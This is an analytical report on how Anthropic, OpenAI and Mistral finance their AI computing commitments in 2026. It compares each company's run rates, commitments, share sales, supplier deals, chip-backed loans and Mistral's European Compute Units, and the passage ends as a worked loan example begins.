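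Such filings are incomplete, as Anthropic's case shows. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings by its suppliers, investors and landlords. It found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, refers only to "a private company". Suppliers were more likely to name Anthropic if its contract was large relative to their own sales. An estimate of OpenAI's commitments based on such filings is therefore likely to miss contracts that are large for OpenAI but small for the supplier.

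### Money from selling shares

Both companies have raised most of their money by selling shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to anintent, a website that credits the figures to TechCrunch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives OpenAI's last valuation as $730 billion, which excludes the new money.

Three investors had pledged $110 billion of that sum in February: Amazon $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion. Amazon held back $35 billion of its share until OpenAI met certain conditions. In December, OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering its target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

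Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. Its flotation in November raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) and others reported $81.3 billion, which was for 980 million shares at $83 each. That figure excludes another 147 million shares, on which the banks running the sale later took up their option.

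Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the flotation and still had $131 billion. Adding the $117 billion gives roughly $249 billion, which is about three and a half times what falls due in the year after September but only 55% of what Anthropic expects to owe by the end of 2030. Customers, lenders or new shareholders will have to provide the other $200 billion or so, as well as money for salaries and other expenses.

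### Suppliers that invest and lend

The seven suppliers that bought shares in Anthropic's flotation were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory-chip maker Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips. Google bought about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. The suppliers' shares carry no votes, so they have little direct say in running Anthropic.

Google had already bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement, which also let Anthropic ask for up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Google can delay part of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google's November purchase reduced the amount still available to $10 billion, so Anthropic received the money sooner but did not gain a new source of finance.

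Amazon's support is tied more closely to its own sales, because Anthropic gets more money as it takes on more of Amazon's computing. Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic shares under an April agreement and offered up to $15 billion more, which Anthropic can draw in steps of $5 billion as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that can be converted into Anthropic shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values those shares at $152.8 billion, based on the flotation price. That is more than the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so a rise in Anthropic's share price can matter more to Amazon than the profit on its cloud contract.

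Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic money to pay for Broadcom's equipment. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its chip rent by issuing notes, which are promises to repay later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If it compounds once a year, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.54 billion after five years. That is expensive for a company with well over $200 billion in hand, so the notes are most useful as a reserve in case other money runs short.

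### Suppliers that borrow to build

Google, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for new data centres partly from the profits of their other businesses. Smaller suppliers need to borrow, and they use a long contract with Anthropic to persuade lenders. Once the site opens, Anthropic's payments cover the supplier's interest and gradually repay the debt.

Nscale depends heavily on this method. The annual value of its contract with Anthropic is about 23 times its annual revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain the finance. Lambda still has to secure the lease on a data centre, and if it fails, $34.9 billion of its contract with Anthropic will end.

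Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with little income outside AI data centres, and predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. SpaceX competes with those companies for customers, so Musk has an interest in discouraging their lenders. But Anthropic also warned investors that suppliers that cannot borrow may deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all. Most of this risk comes later, because only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements falls within the first year.

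### Companies created to buy chips

Chips are harder to finance than buildings because they lose value within a few years. One solution is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own particular assets. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged one to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

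Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the plan as of June 2026. Investors would lend the vehicle roughly $36 billion by buying three classes of notes: $6 billion and $25 billion in the two senior classes, which are repaid first, and $4.5 billion in a junior class, which bears losses first. The vehicle would buy chips with the money and repay investors from Anthropic's rent. The planners intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, although Anthropic would still owe rent under the lease.

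If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle could lease or sell the chips to someone else, but it might not raise enough to repay the debt. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the vehicle's roughly $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The guarantee makes it easier for the vehicle to borrow, but it means Broadcom could lose money on chips it has already sold.

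### Are the deals circular?

Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's money can return to it as sales. Google, for example, bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average $16.5 billion a year, so Anthropic could return the money in about seven months. Google would then report $10 billion of cloud revenue that it had, in effect, financed itself. Investors might mistake this revenue for independent demand and value both companies more highly, which would also raise the value of Google's Anthropic shares.

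Defenders can reply that supplier finance is common. Manufacturers of aircraft and telephone equipment have long lent to their customers, and the purchases were real. Supplier finance becomes dangerous when buyers have no other way to pay, but Anthropic's customers paid it nearly twice as much in the first half of 2026 as it spent on computing. Suppliers provided only 22% of the $119.5 billion raised in November, and other investors paid the same price per share.

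The amounts for individual suppliers partly support this reply. Google invested about $20 billion in Anthropic in 2026 and has offered another $10 billion, which together equal about a quarter of the minimum value of its contract with Anthropic. Amazon's 2026 investment and remaining offer total $20 billion, or 18% of its contract's minimum. Most of the money for both contracts will therefore have to come from elsewhere, but the suppliers' share is substantial. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models, so some of its revenue comes from its suppliers.

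For Anthropic, the objection is weak as a claim that suppliers are inventing demand, but stronger as a warning about risk. Broadcom has sold equipment for Anthropic's use, bought its shares, offered to lend it money for rent and guaranteed debt on its chips. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could lose on all four at once.

The objection is stronger for OpenAI. Amazon and Nvidia pledged up to $80 billion, or about two thirds, of the $122 billion it raised by March 2026, while suppliers provided 22% in Anthropic's November sales. In October 2025, AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a token price as OpenAI buys AMD's chips and meets other conditions. If AMD's share price rises, OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips. OpenAI also has paying customers, but outsiders cannot check how much of its computing bill they cover until it publishes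 its accounts.

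## How large is the gap when the figures are put on the same basis?

Dividing a company's commitments by its annual sales shows how large they are relative to its business. Anthropic's sales are easy to establish because it publishes accounts. Mistral and OpenAI release only run rates and forecasts, and press reports of those figures conflict.

### Mistral's run rate and forecasts

In February 2026 Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral's annualised revenue had risen from $20 million to more than $400 million in a year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. That implies sales of about $33 million in January.

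The starting figure of $20 million may be too low. Latka's *Mistral AI revenue, valuation & funding* (2026), a page in a company-finance database, lists $42 million for December 2024 and $60 million for March 2025. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* cites an earlier FT report that revenue had tripled since early 2025, which implies a starting point of about $33 million. Mistral's sales therefore grew between seven and twenty times. The $400 million figure matters more for the comparison. Asplund's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* gives the same figure for January 2026, but that estimate may rest on Mensch's own statements.

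Mistral's growth rate by then is also unclear. According to Maddyness, it reported €300 million (about $350 million) of annual recurring revenue (ARR) in September 2025. If Mistral calculated ARR the same way as its run rate, its sales grew only about 15% over the next four months. The September figure may instead have included contracts that were not yet bringing in money.

Mensch forecast more than €1 billion ($1.2 billion) of revenue for 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, according to Telecom Live's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). In February the target was $1 billion of ARR by the end of the year, which is much easier to reach. If monthly sales rose in equal steps from $33 million in January to $83 million in December, Mistral would reach a $1 billion run rate but sell only about $700 million over the year. To sell $1.2 billion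 from the same starting point, it would need December sales of about $167 million, a run rate of $2 billion.

Mistral may not have lowered its forecast between January and February. Maddyness quotes Mensch at Davos as saying "We should exceed one billion in revenue by the end of the year", which could mean the run rate in December rather than total sales for the year. On 12 May, Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into dependence on foreign technology that Mistral was aiming for 1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, without naming a currency (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). A run rate is the more plausible meaning, because selling €1 billion within the year would require monthly sales to grow fivefold in 11 months.

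Mistral does not appear to have published a newer run rate than February's. Latka still listed $400 million as the latest figure on 30 October, but this is weak evidence because Latka also lists 350 employees for June, while Mensch told the inquiry in May that Mistral had 1,000. The best available figure for late 2026 is the $1 billion target.

### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which Tully compares with $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue for the year reached $33.24 billion by the end of September, so third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion, or $68 billion annualised.

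Anthropic's announced run rates agree well with its accounts. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion annualises to $46 billion, and in May, the middle of that quarter, it announced a run rate above $47 billion. Asplund puts the run rate at $14 billion in February, so it more than tripled in about three months.

Growth seems to have slowed after July. The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. August and September would have had to average only about $69 billion for the whole quarter to average $68 billion. Annualised third-quarter revenue is therefore unlikely to be far below Anthropic's run rate at the end of September.

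### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

Asplund puts OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 at $20 billion. Reports of its growth since then have varied widely, as Dina (2026) describes in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the run rate had passed $40 billion by mid-August. On 29 September Axios reported that it was nearing $70 billion, but on 8 October the FT put it at close to $50 billion at the end of September. The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

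The $20 billion difference between OpenAI's September and December annual sales figures comes from how they count sales through cloud companies, not from lost sales, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so it would report $80 of revenue on an equivalent sale, although both companies would end up with $80. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules, and that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

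Accounts differ on the source of the $70 billion figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors, while the FT attributed it to the investors themselves. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

Friar's growth rate fits a September run rate of $50 billion better than one of $70 billion. At that rate, $50 billion in September implies about $29 billion at the end of June, and the $40 billion reported for mid-August is halfway between them. A September figure of $70 billion would imply $41 billion at the end of June, so reports that OpenAI had passed $40 billion by mid-August would have been well out of date. The investor may also have added 70% to the $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. The $70 billion would then be partly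 a mistake and a poor guide to OpenAI's sales under Anthropic's method.

The $50 billion is therefore the better figure for OpenAI, but its exact basis is unknown. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number.

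In October, OpenAI told investors that its run rate would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg. November's figure was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion by then. The run rate would need to grow 40% in December to meet the October forecast. The Wall Street Journal attributed the shortfall at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

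### Commitments compared with sales

Mistral has not disclosed the length of its Swedish lease, so the table below spreads the €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion) over five years, the period Mensch used when explaining data centre costs to the inquiry. Anthropic's February total combines its purchase commitments with its leases that had not started at the end of 2025. OpenAI's totals are the spending targets it gave investors, which include plans without contracts. The table counts 2026 to 2030 as five years.

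| | Mistral, Feb 2026 | Mistral, late 2026 | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 | OpenAI, Feb 2026 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $0.4 billion | $1 billion (target) | $14 billion | $68 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Total commitment | $1.42 billion (Sweden only) | $1.42 billion (Sweden only) | $105 billion | $900.9 billion | $600 billion (target) | $856 billion (target) |
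| Years covered | 5 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | Not known | To 2045 | 5 | 5 |
| Commitment per year | $0.28 billion | $0.28 billion | Not known | $70.7 billion (first year) | $120 billion | $171 billion |
| Total divided by run rate | 3.6 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 13 | 30 | 17 |
| Yearly amount divided by run rate | 0.7 | 0.3 | Not known | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

In absolute terms, Anthropic's total is more than 600 times the Swedish sum of $1.42 billion, and its payments for the next year alone are about 50 times that sum. The Swedish sum was equal to more than three and a half years of Mistral's sales at January's pace.

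Anthropic's total is still larger relative to its sales, at about 13 times its run rate compared with 3.6 times for Mistral. But Anthropic has until 2045 to pay, and the $70.7 billion due in the first year is about equal to its annualised third-quarter revenue. Mistral's project would cost 0.7 times its February run rate each year if the payments were spread over five years, or nearly 0.4 times if they were spread over ten. On the five-year assumption, the annual cost of a single 23 MW facility, relative to Mistral's sales, would be not far below the first-year cost of all Anthropic's computing contracts relative to Anthropic's sales.

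The Swedish project should become a smaller burden as Mistral grows, falling to 1.4 times its run rate if the company reaches its $1 billion target. Anthropic's ratio of commitments to sales has instead risen from 7.5 to 13, because its commitments grew more than eightfold while its sales grew almost fivefold.

Mistral is also falling further behind in sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue was 35 times Mistral's in February, and it will be about 68 times as large even if Mistral meets its target.

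OpenAI has the highest ratios of the three. Its late-2026 target averages $171 billion a year, or 3.4 times its run rate. Over much the same period, from October 2026 to the end of 2030, Anthropic expects to incur costs of $451.6 billion, an average of $106 billion a year, or 1.6 times its annualised sales. Using the disputed $70 billion figure for OpenAI's sales would reduce its ratio to 2.4, still well above Anthropic's. However, OpenAI can cut a target more easily than Anthropic can leave a contract, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before 2030.

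OpenAI's ratio for February also depends heavily on which announcement is used. The $600 billion target was 30 times its run rate, while the $1.4 trillion over eight years that Altman had described three months earlier was 70 times. The two plans are closer in average yearly spending, at $120 billion and $175 billion.

### What sales leave out

Two companies with the same sales may have very different amounts left to pay for new computing. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore. That loss is larger than its quarterly sales would be at its current run rate, $12.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue includes the money that cloud companies keep from partner sales, which makes its ratios look somewhat better.

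Companies also pay for computing by selling shares, so their valuations matter. Asplund puts Mistral's valuation in early 2026 at $13.8 billion, or 34 times its annualised revenue, compared with 27 times for Anthropic and 25 for OpenAI. Investors were therefore paying more for each dollar of Mistral's sales than for the other two companies', which made it easier for Mistral to take on a project large relative to those sales.

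The Swedish project was modest relative to Mistral's valuation, at about 10%. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* later announced that Mistral had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which reduced the share to below 6%. Anthropic's commitments equal about 60% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Landymore gives for its flotation. OpenAI's $856 billion target is about the same as its $852 billion valuation in March.

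### How far the comparison holds

The comparison's biggest weakness is that it sets one Mistral project against two whole companies. Adding just the $830 million loan for chips at Mistral's site near Paris raises Mistral's total to $2.25 billion, or 5.6 times its February run rate, which is much closer to Anthropic's ratio of 7.5 at the time.

Mistral set aside €1 billion for capital expenditure, according to Maddyness, and Mensch told the inquiry that the company was devoting 1 billion to research and development in 2026. The two figures may overlap, and may include some of the spending in Sweden. Even so, the research budget alone is larger than the roughly $700 million in sales that Mistral would make in 2026 if its run rate rose to its target in equal steps.

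Anthropic's total, by contrast, may be too high for this purpose because $213.8 billion of the $900.9 billion comes from conditional or terminable arrangements. Without them, the total is about $687 billion, or 10 times Anthropic's annualised sales.

Mistral publishes nothing comparable to Anthropic's prospectus, which contains audited accounts and a schedule of obligations. French companies generally have to file annual accounts with a commercial court registry, but Mistral's 2025 accounts predate the Swedish deal, and its 2026 accounts will not be due until 2027. Mensch's sworn testimony is the strongest public evidence of Mistral's finances in 2026, but it gives round numbers and targets.

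The ratios also compare sales in February with a facility that will open in 2027. Mensch told the inquiry that one gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion over five years and, if run well, can bring in about $20 billion a year. At that rate, 23 MW would bring in $460 million a year, more than Mistral's entire run rate in February. Mistral may earn less, because Mensch's estimate is for a much larger site and assumes that customers buy the output. Mistral also needs computing power to train its own models, although The Decoder reports that it does this at night on chips that serve customers during the day.

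## How does Mistral pay for data centres that its sales cannot cover?

Mistral was selling about $33 million of services a month when it announced its €1.2 billion project in Sweden, and it also had to pay researchers. It therefore relies mainly on outside money for its data centres. It sells shares, borrows from banks and signs contracts for capacity it has yet to build, and public bodies take part in all three.

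| Source of money | Amount | What Mistral gives in return | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sales, September 2025 and September 2026 | €4.7 billion | Just over a quarter of the company | Shareholders |
| Bank loan, March 2026 | $830 million | Repayment with interest | Mistral's shareholders, then the banks |
| Microsoft's agreement, July 2026 | Billions of dollars | Computing capacity in Europe | Depends on terms that neither company has published |
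| European Compute Units, August 2026 | Not disclosed | Computing capacity for about five years | Customers, if Mistral builds late |

### Selling shares

The law firm Orrick (2026), which has advised Mistral since its founding, lists five funding rounds. Mistral raised €1.09 billion in three rounds between June 2023 and June 2024, less than the €1.2 billion price of the Swedish project. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A year later, Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads.

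Both valuations include the new money, so dividing the sum raised by the valuation gives the share of the company sold. Investors in the 2025 round received about 14.5%. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives a more exact valuation for the later round, in which investors received about 14.1%. Someone who owned 10% of Mistral before the two rounds and bought no more shares would now own about 7.3%.

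Mistral got better terms the second time, since it raised €1.3 billion more for a slightly smaller stake. Its headline valuation rose by about 80% in a year, but FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) estimates that existing shares gained about 54%, because part of the rise came from the new cash. FW.MEDIA adds that Mistral has not said whether any existing shareholders sold shares in the round. If they did, the company received less than €3 billion.

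Mistral pays no interest on the money it raises by selling shares and never has to repay it. But shareholders lose money before lenders do if the data centres earn too little, so they expect a higher return than a bank would. An investor who wants to double their money in five years needs a return of about 15% a year, and Mistral would have to be worth more than €42 billion by then. This makes selling shares an expensive way to pay for chips, which may be obsolete after five years.

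Mistral said that the 2026 round would pay for research, training capacity, infrastructure and expansion abroad, but it did not say how much would go to each. In *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026), Mensch said the money would build data centres whose capacity Mistral can also rent to others. He expected the computing power that Mistral owns to "grow around 100% in the next five years". He may have meant that Mistral would own close to 100% of the computing power it uses, because he had just said that it aims to rely fully on capacity it builds itself. Doubling its capacity would also fall far short of its plans to grow from 44 MW near Paris to 1 GW across Europe by 2030.

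At the prices per megawatt given earlier, the €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) raised in the round would buy 70 to 110 MW of capacity, including chips, if Mistral spent none of it on research or salaries. A gigawatt would cost 9 to 14 times as much, which is more than investors think the whole company is worth, so Mistral cannot reach its target by selling shares alone.

### Borrowing to buy chips

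On 30 March 2026 Mistral announced a loan of $830 million (€722 million) for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips at a data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The lenders are BNP Paribas, Bpifrance, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG. The French company Eclairion owns and runs the data centre, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). So Mistral rents space there for its own machines, as it will in Sweden.

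The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, well above the $25,000 to $40,000 that Fortune gave for a single GPU, but it also covers installing, operating and maintaining the equipment, according to Linklaters, which advised the banks. Mistral's lawyers at Gide say only that the loan "will contribute to" the purchase, so Mistral may be paying part of the bill itself.

The loan's interest rate and term are unknown. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, reported that Mistral had not disclosed the conditions, and neither law firm gives them. If Mistral repaid the $830 million in equal parts over five years, it would pay $166 million a year before interest, about 40% of its annual revenue run rate in February.

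Gide says the loan has two parts, of about $720 million and €94 million. Lawyers for Mistral and the banks worked on hedging contracts, which protect a borrower against changes in interest rates or exchange rates. Mistral needs this protection if its customers pay mostly in euros, because a stronger dollar would make most of its debt harder to repay.

Linklaters calls the deal Europe's first "limited recourse" loan for GPUs. In this kind of loan, the bank relies mainly on the assets it has financed and the income they earn, and has only restricted rights against the rest of the company, whereas in an ordinary corporate loan it can pursue everything the borrower owns. If the Bruyères site failed, Mistral could therefore lose the chips and the money it had put into them but keep its models and much of its other property. Banks normally charge more for such loans because they bear more of the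 risk.

### Why banks accept chips and contracts as security

If Mistral stopped paying, the banks could sell the chips or rent them out. The company set up to buy chips for Anthropic could do the same with its chips if Anthropic stopped paying. Nvidia's chips are suited to this because many companies already run their software on them, but the chips may lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan.

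Suppose, for illustration, that chips lose 30% of their remaining value each year, and that a bank lends their full price, to be repaid in equal instalments over five years. After two years the borrower still owes 60% of the price, but the chips are worth only 49% of it. On an $830 million loan, the bank would be about $90 million short if it had to sell the chips then. If the borrower had paid a fifth of the price itself, the chips would always be worth at least slightly more than the debt. A company that has just sold shares can make that upfront payment, so Mistral's share sales help it to borrow.

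Long customer contracts let the bank rely on the customer's finances as well as Mistral's. They also fix Mistral's income, so a fall in the market price of computing does not immediately endanger the loan. If the customer fails, the bank still has the chips as collateral. The cloud company Nscale also uses long customer contracts to persuade lenders.

These two protections are weakest when demand for AI falls everywhere. Customers then press for lower prices or struggle to pay, and the chips are hard to sell because other owners are selling theirs. The bank also depends on Eclairion, because chips in its data centre earn nothing unless it keeps supplying power and cooling. A careful lender would therefore want Eclairion's agreement to keep the machines running if Mistral stopped paying.

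Outsiders do not know which contracts support the Bruyères loan. Linklaters expected the site to train models for Mistral and its customers, as well as run finished ones. Gide adds that the site "will notably be made available to Nvidia". This may mean that Nvidia rents some of the capacity, which would make it Mistral's supplier, shareholder and customer, or it could refer to technical cooperation on Nvidia's latest chips.

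Mistral also lists two of the banks, BNP Paribas and Bpifrance, as existing shareholders. A bank that owns shares may make a loan that others would refuse, because it also gains if the company grows. But five other banks lent too, so share ownership cannot fully explain the lending.

### Fluidstack's withdrawal

The loan came shortly after a setback at the same site. In March 2025 Fluidstack, a London-founded company that rents out AI computing, announced a plan with Eclairion to build Europe's largest GPU supercomputer there for Mistral, to be delivered that year. On 18 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had left the project, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). Fluidstack also dropped a plan for a one-gigawatt data centre at Bosquel in northern France.

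Mistral announced the loan 12 days after Bloomberg's report, but the withdrawal may not have caused the loan. Seven banks could hardly have examined and agreed Europe's first loan of this type in 12 days, so Mistral must have started negotiating before the report. Fluidstack may have told Mistral of its plans long before the press found out, or Mistral may have decided independently to own the chips.

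If Fluidstack had planned to own the chips and rent them to Mistral, its departure would explain why Mistral had to raise the money itself. By buying the chips, Mistral took on the debt and the risk that they will sit idle, but it also keeps the profit that Fluidstack would have made. Laurent points out that Mistral did not name its industrial partners at the site when it announced the loan.

The project took longer than Fluidstack had promised. At the time of the loan, Linklaters expected the equipment to start operating in the second quarter of 2026. Mealha reported in September that the site was running.

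Fluidstack left France for larger contracts in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement, worth about 60 times Mistral's loan, to build data centres for Anthropic in New York and Texas. American spending can slow Mistral down even inside France, because Mistral and Anthropic compete for the same builders and for Nvidia's chips.

### How European Compute Units work

In August 2026 Mistral began to sell capacity that it had not yet built. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) introduced European Compute Units (ECUs), contracts in which several large companies pool their future demand. An ECU works roughly as follows:

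1. A customer commits to spend money with Mistral for about five years. It cannot leave early, according to Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, whom Stanciuc (2026), in *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*, cites.
2. Mistral adds the commitments together and uses the total to decide how much to build, and where.
3. Mistral shows the contracts to banks as evidence of future income and borrows to buy the chips.
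4. When the site opens, the customer spends its units on any of Mistral's computing products, such as renting chips or running models. Mistral repays the banks from the customer's payments.

Mistral does not appear to have announced a loan backed by ECUs, so the borrowing step is still a plan. The plan resembles how developers finance power stations, by selling the electricity years ahead.

Customers take the risk that Mistral may build late or not at all, and that the price of computing may fall below what they agreed to pay. In return, they get reserved capacity in Europe, where Mistral says capacity is "scarce, fragmented, and difficult to secure". They can also switch between products, which matters because few companies can predict what AI they will need in 2031.

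Mistral gives up some freedom, because it cannot train its own models on capacity it has promised to customers unless they leave it idle. It also has to deliver that capacity, but it has not published what it owes a customer if a site opens late. A fair contract would delay or reduce the customer's payments in that case, but the bank is relying on those payments.

Stanciuc names five anchor customers: ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, the French consulting firm Capgemini, the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts, and the shipping group CMA CGM. None of their commitments is public. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030*, the coalition will support 200 MW of infrastructure by the end of 2027.

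The five anchor customers probably cover only a modest part of the planned 200 MW, so Mistral will need many more. At the $20 billion a year that Mensch expects from a gigawatt, 200 MW should bring in about $4 billion a year. For five customers to provide that, each would have to spend an average of $800 million a year, twice what all of Mistral's customers together were paying it in February.

### Are the anchor customers independent?

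Stanciuc objects that the list shows less demand than it seems to. ASML led Mistral's 2025 share sale, and an order from an investor is weak evidence of what other companies would buy. Caisse des Dépôts is a French state institution, so it may have signed for political reasons. Its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, gave that reading some support when he called innovating without foreign suppliers "an imperative for Europe" in Mistral AI's announcement.

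One reply is that ASML would gain little by buying computing it did not need. Its stake from the 2025 round was at most 14.5%, so it would recover no more than €14.50 of every €100 of unnecessary spending through the value of its shares, unless other investors paid more for them because of the order. Amadeus and Capgemini are not on the list of investors that Mistral published in September. CMA CGM's chairman, Rodolphe Saadé, said thousands of its employees were already using Mistral's technology.

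A bank cares less about a customer's motive than about its ability to pay. ASML and Caisse des Dépôts are both far safer debtors than Mistral, and a contract without an early exit binds them whether they signed out of need or loyalty. But few other companies own part of Mistral or have a duty to promote French technology, so these orders are weak evidence of how easily Mistral will find its next 50 customers.

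### Microsoft buys from Mistral

Microsoft is a much larger customer. It is buying capacity from Mistral, although the headline of Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, could suggest an investment or a loan. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July 2026 that the deal included no new stake in Mistral. In its summary, Microsoft describes "a multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft" to use Mistral's GPUs for its own cloud and AI services.

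Under this agreement, Microsoft rents from Mistral, whereas AI developers such as Anthropic usually rent from Microsoft. According to Microsoft and Mistral (2026), Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the agreement helps Microsoft meet growing demand in Europe. Microsoft's cloud customers will be able to build software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft will also sell some of Mistral's models through its products, which may bring Mistral further revenue.

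Mensch declined to give Dastin the details, so the exact amount, the length of the contract and the terms for ending it are unknown. "Multibillion" reasonably means at least $2 billion. Over five years, $2 billion would be $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's run rate in February.

The agreement is also valuable because Microsoft is one of the safest borrowers in the world. A bank that would hesitate to lend against Mistral's own sales can lend against Microsoft's payments with much less worry. But this leaves Mistral dependent on one customer, which may not renew if it builds enough data centres of its own in Europe. Mistral would then have to find new users for ageing chips.

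Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) announced a later collaboration "in the hundreds of millions of Euros" with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company. The two companies will develop models together, and Mistral will explore using HUMAIN's data centres. They did not say how much each will pay the other, so the sum may include costs for Mistral as well as income.

### Public money

Governments have supported Mistral by buying its shares, lending to it and becoming its customers. The Scaleup Europe Fund invested in Mistral but has not published how much. The European Commission set up the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, and chose the investment firm EQT to manage it. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the fund's size as roughly €5 billion. Luxembourg bought shares directly in the same round, and France's public investment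 bank, Bpifrance, added to its earlier stake.

Bpifrance is also one of the seven banks behind the Bruyères loan, as is La Banque Postale, which belongs to France's state-controlled postal group. Caisse des Dépôts, the ECU customer, owns about half of Bpifrance. French public institutions therefore have three separate interests in Mistral's success, and taxpayers could lose on all three if it failed.

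These are investments, loans and purchases that Mistral has to reward or repay, not grants. Private investors and banks took part each time, which is some evidence that the terms were not simply a gift. Public backing may still lower Mistral's costs. Private lenders may charge less because they assume France would not let its leading AI company collapse, though the government has not promised this.

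The EU also plans AI "gigafactories", large data centres funded by public and private money. Mealha reports that in July 2026 the Commission opened tenders for up to seven of them. It hopes to attract more than €30 billion of investment, and the sites should open in 2027 or 2028.

Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, argues that the gigafactories lack customers. It says only leading AI labs generate enough work to fill such a site, and Mistral is the only one in Europe. Mistral could therefore demand good terms as a tenant, and it would not have to borrow for the chips. But Mensch wants Mistral to rely on capacity it builds itself. The gigafactories could also hurt Mistral by offering subsidised capacity to the companies it hopes will buy ECUs.

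### How much customer commitment does a €1 billion loan need?

Mistral has not published the terms of its loans or ECUs, so all the figures for interest, costs and safety margins in the following example are assumptions.

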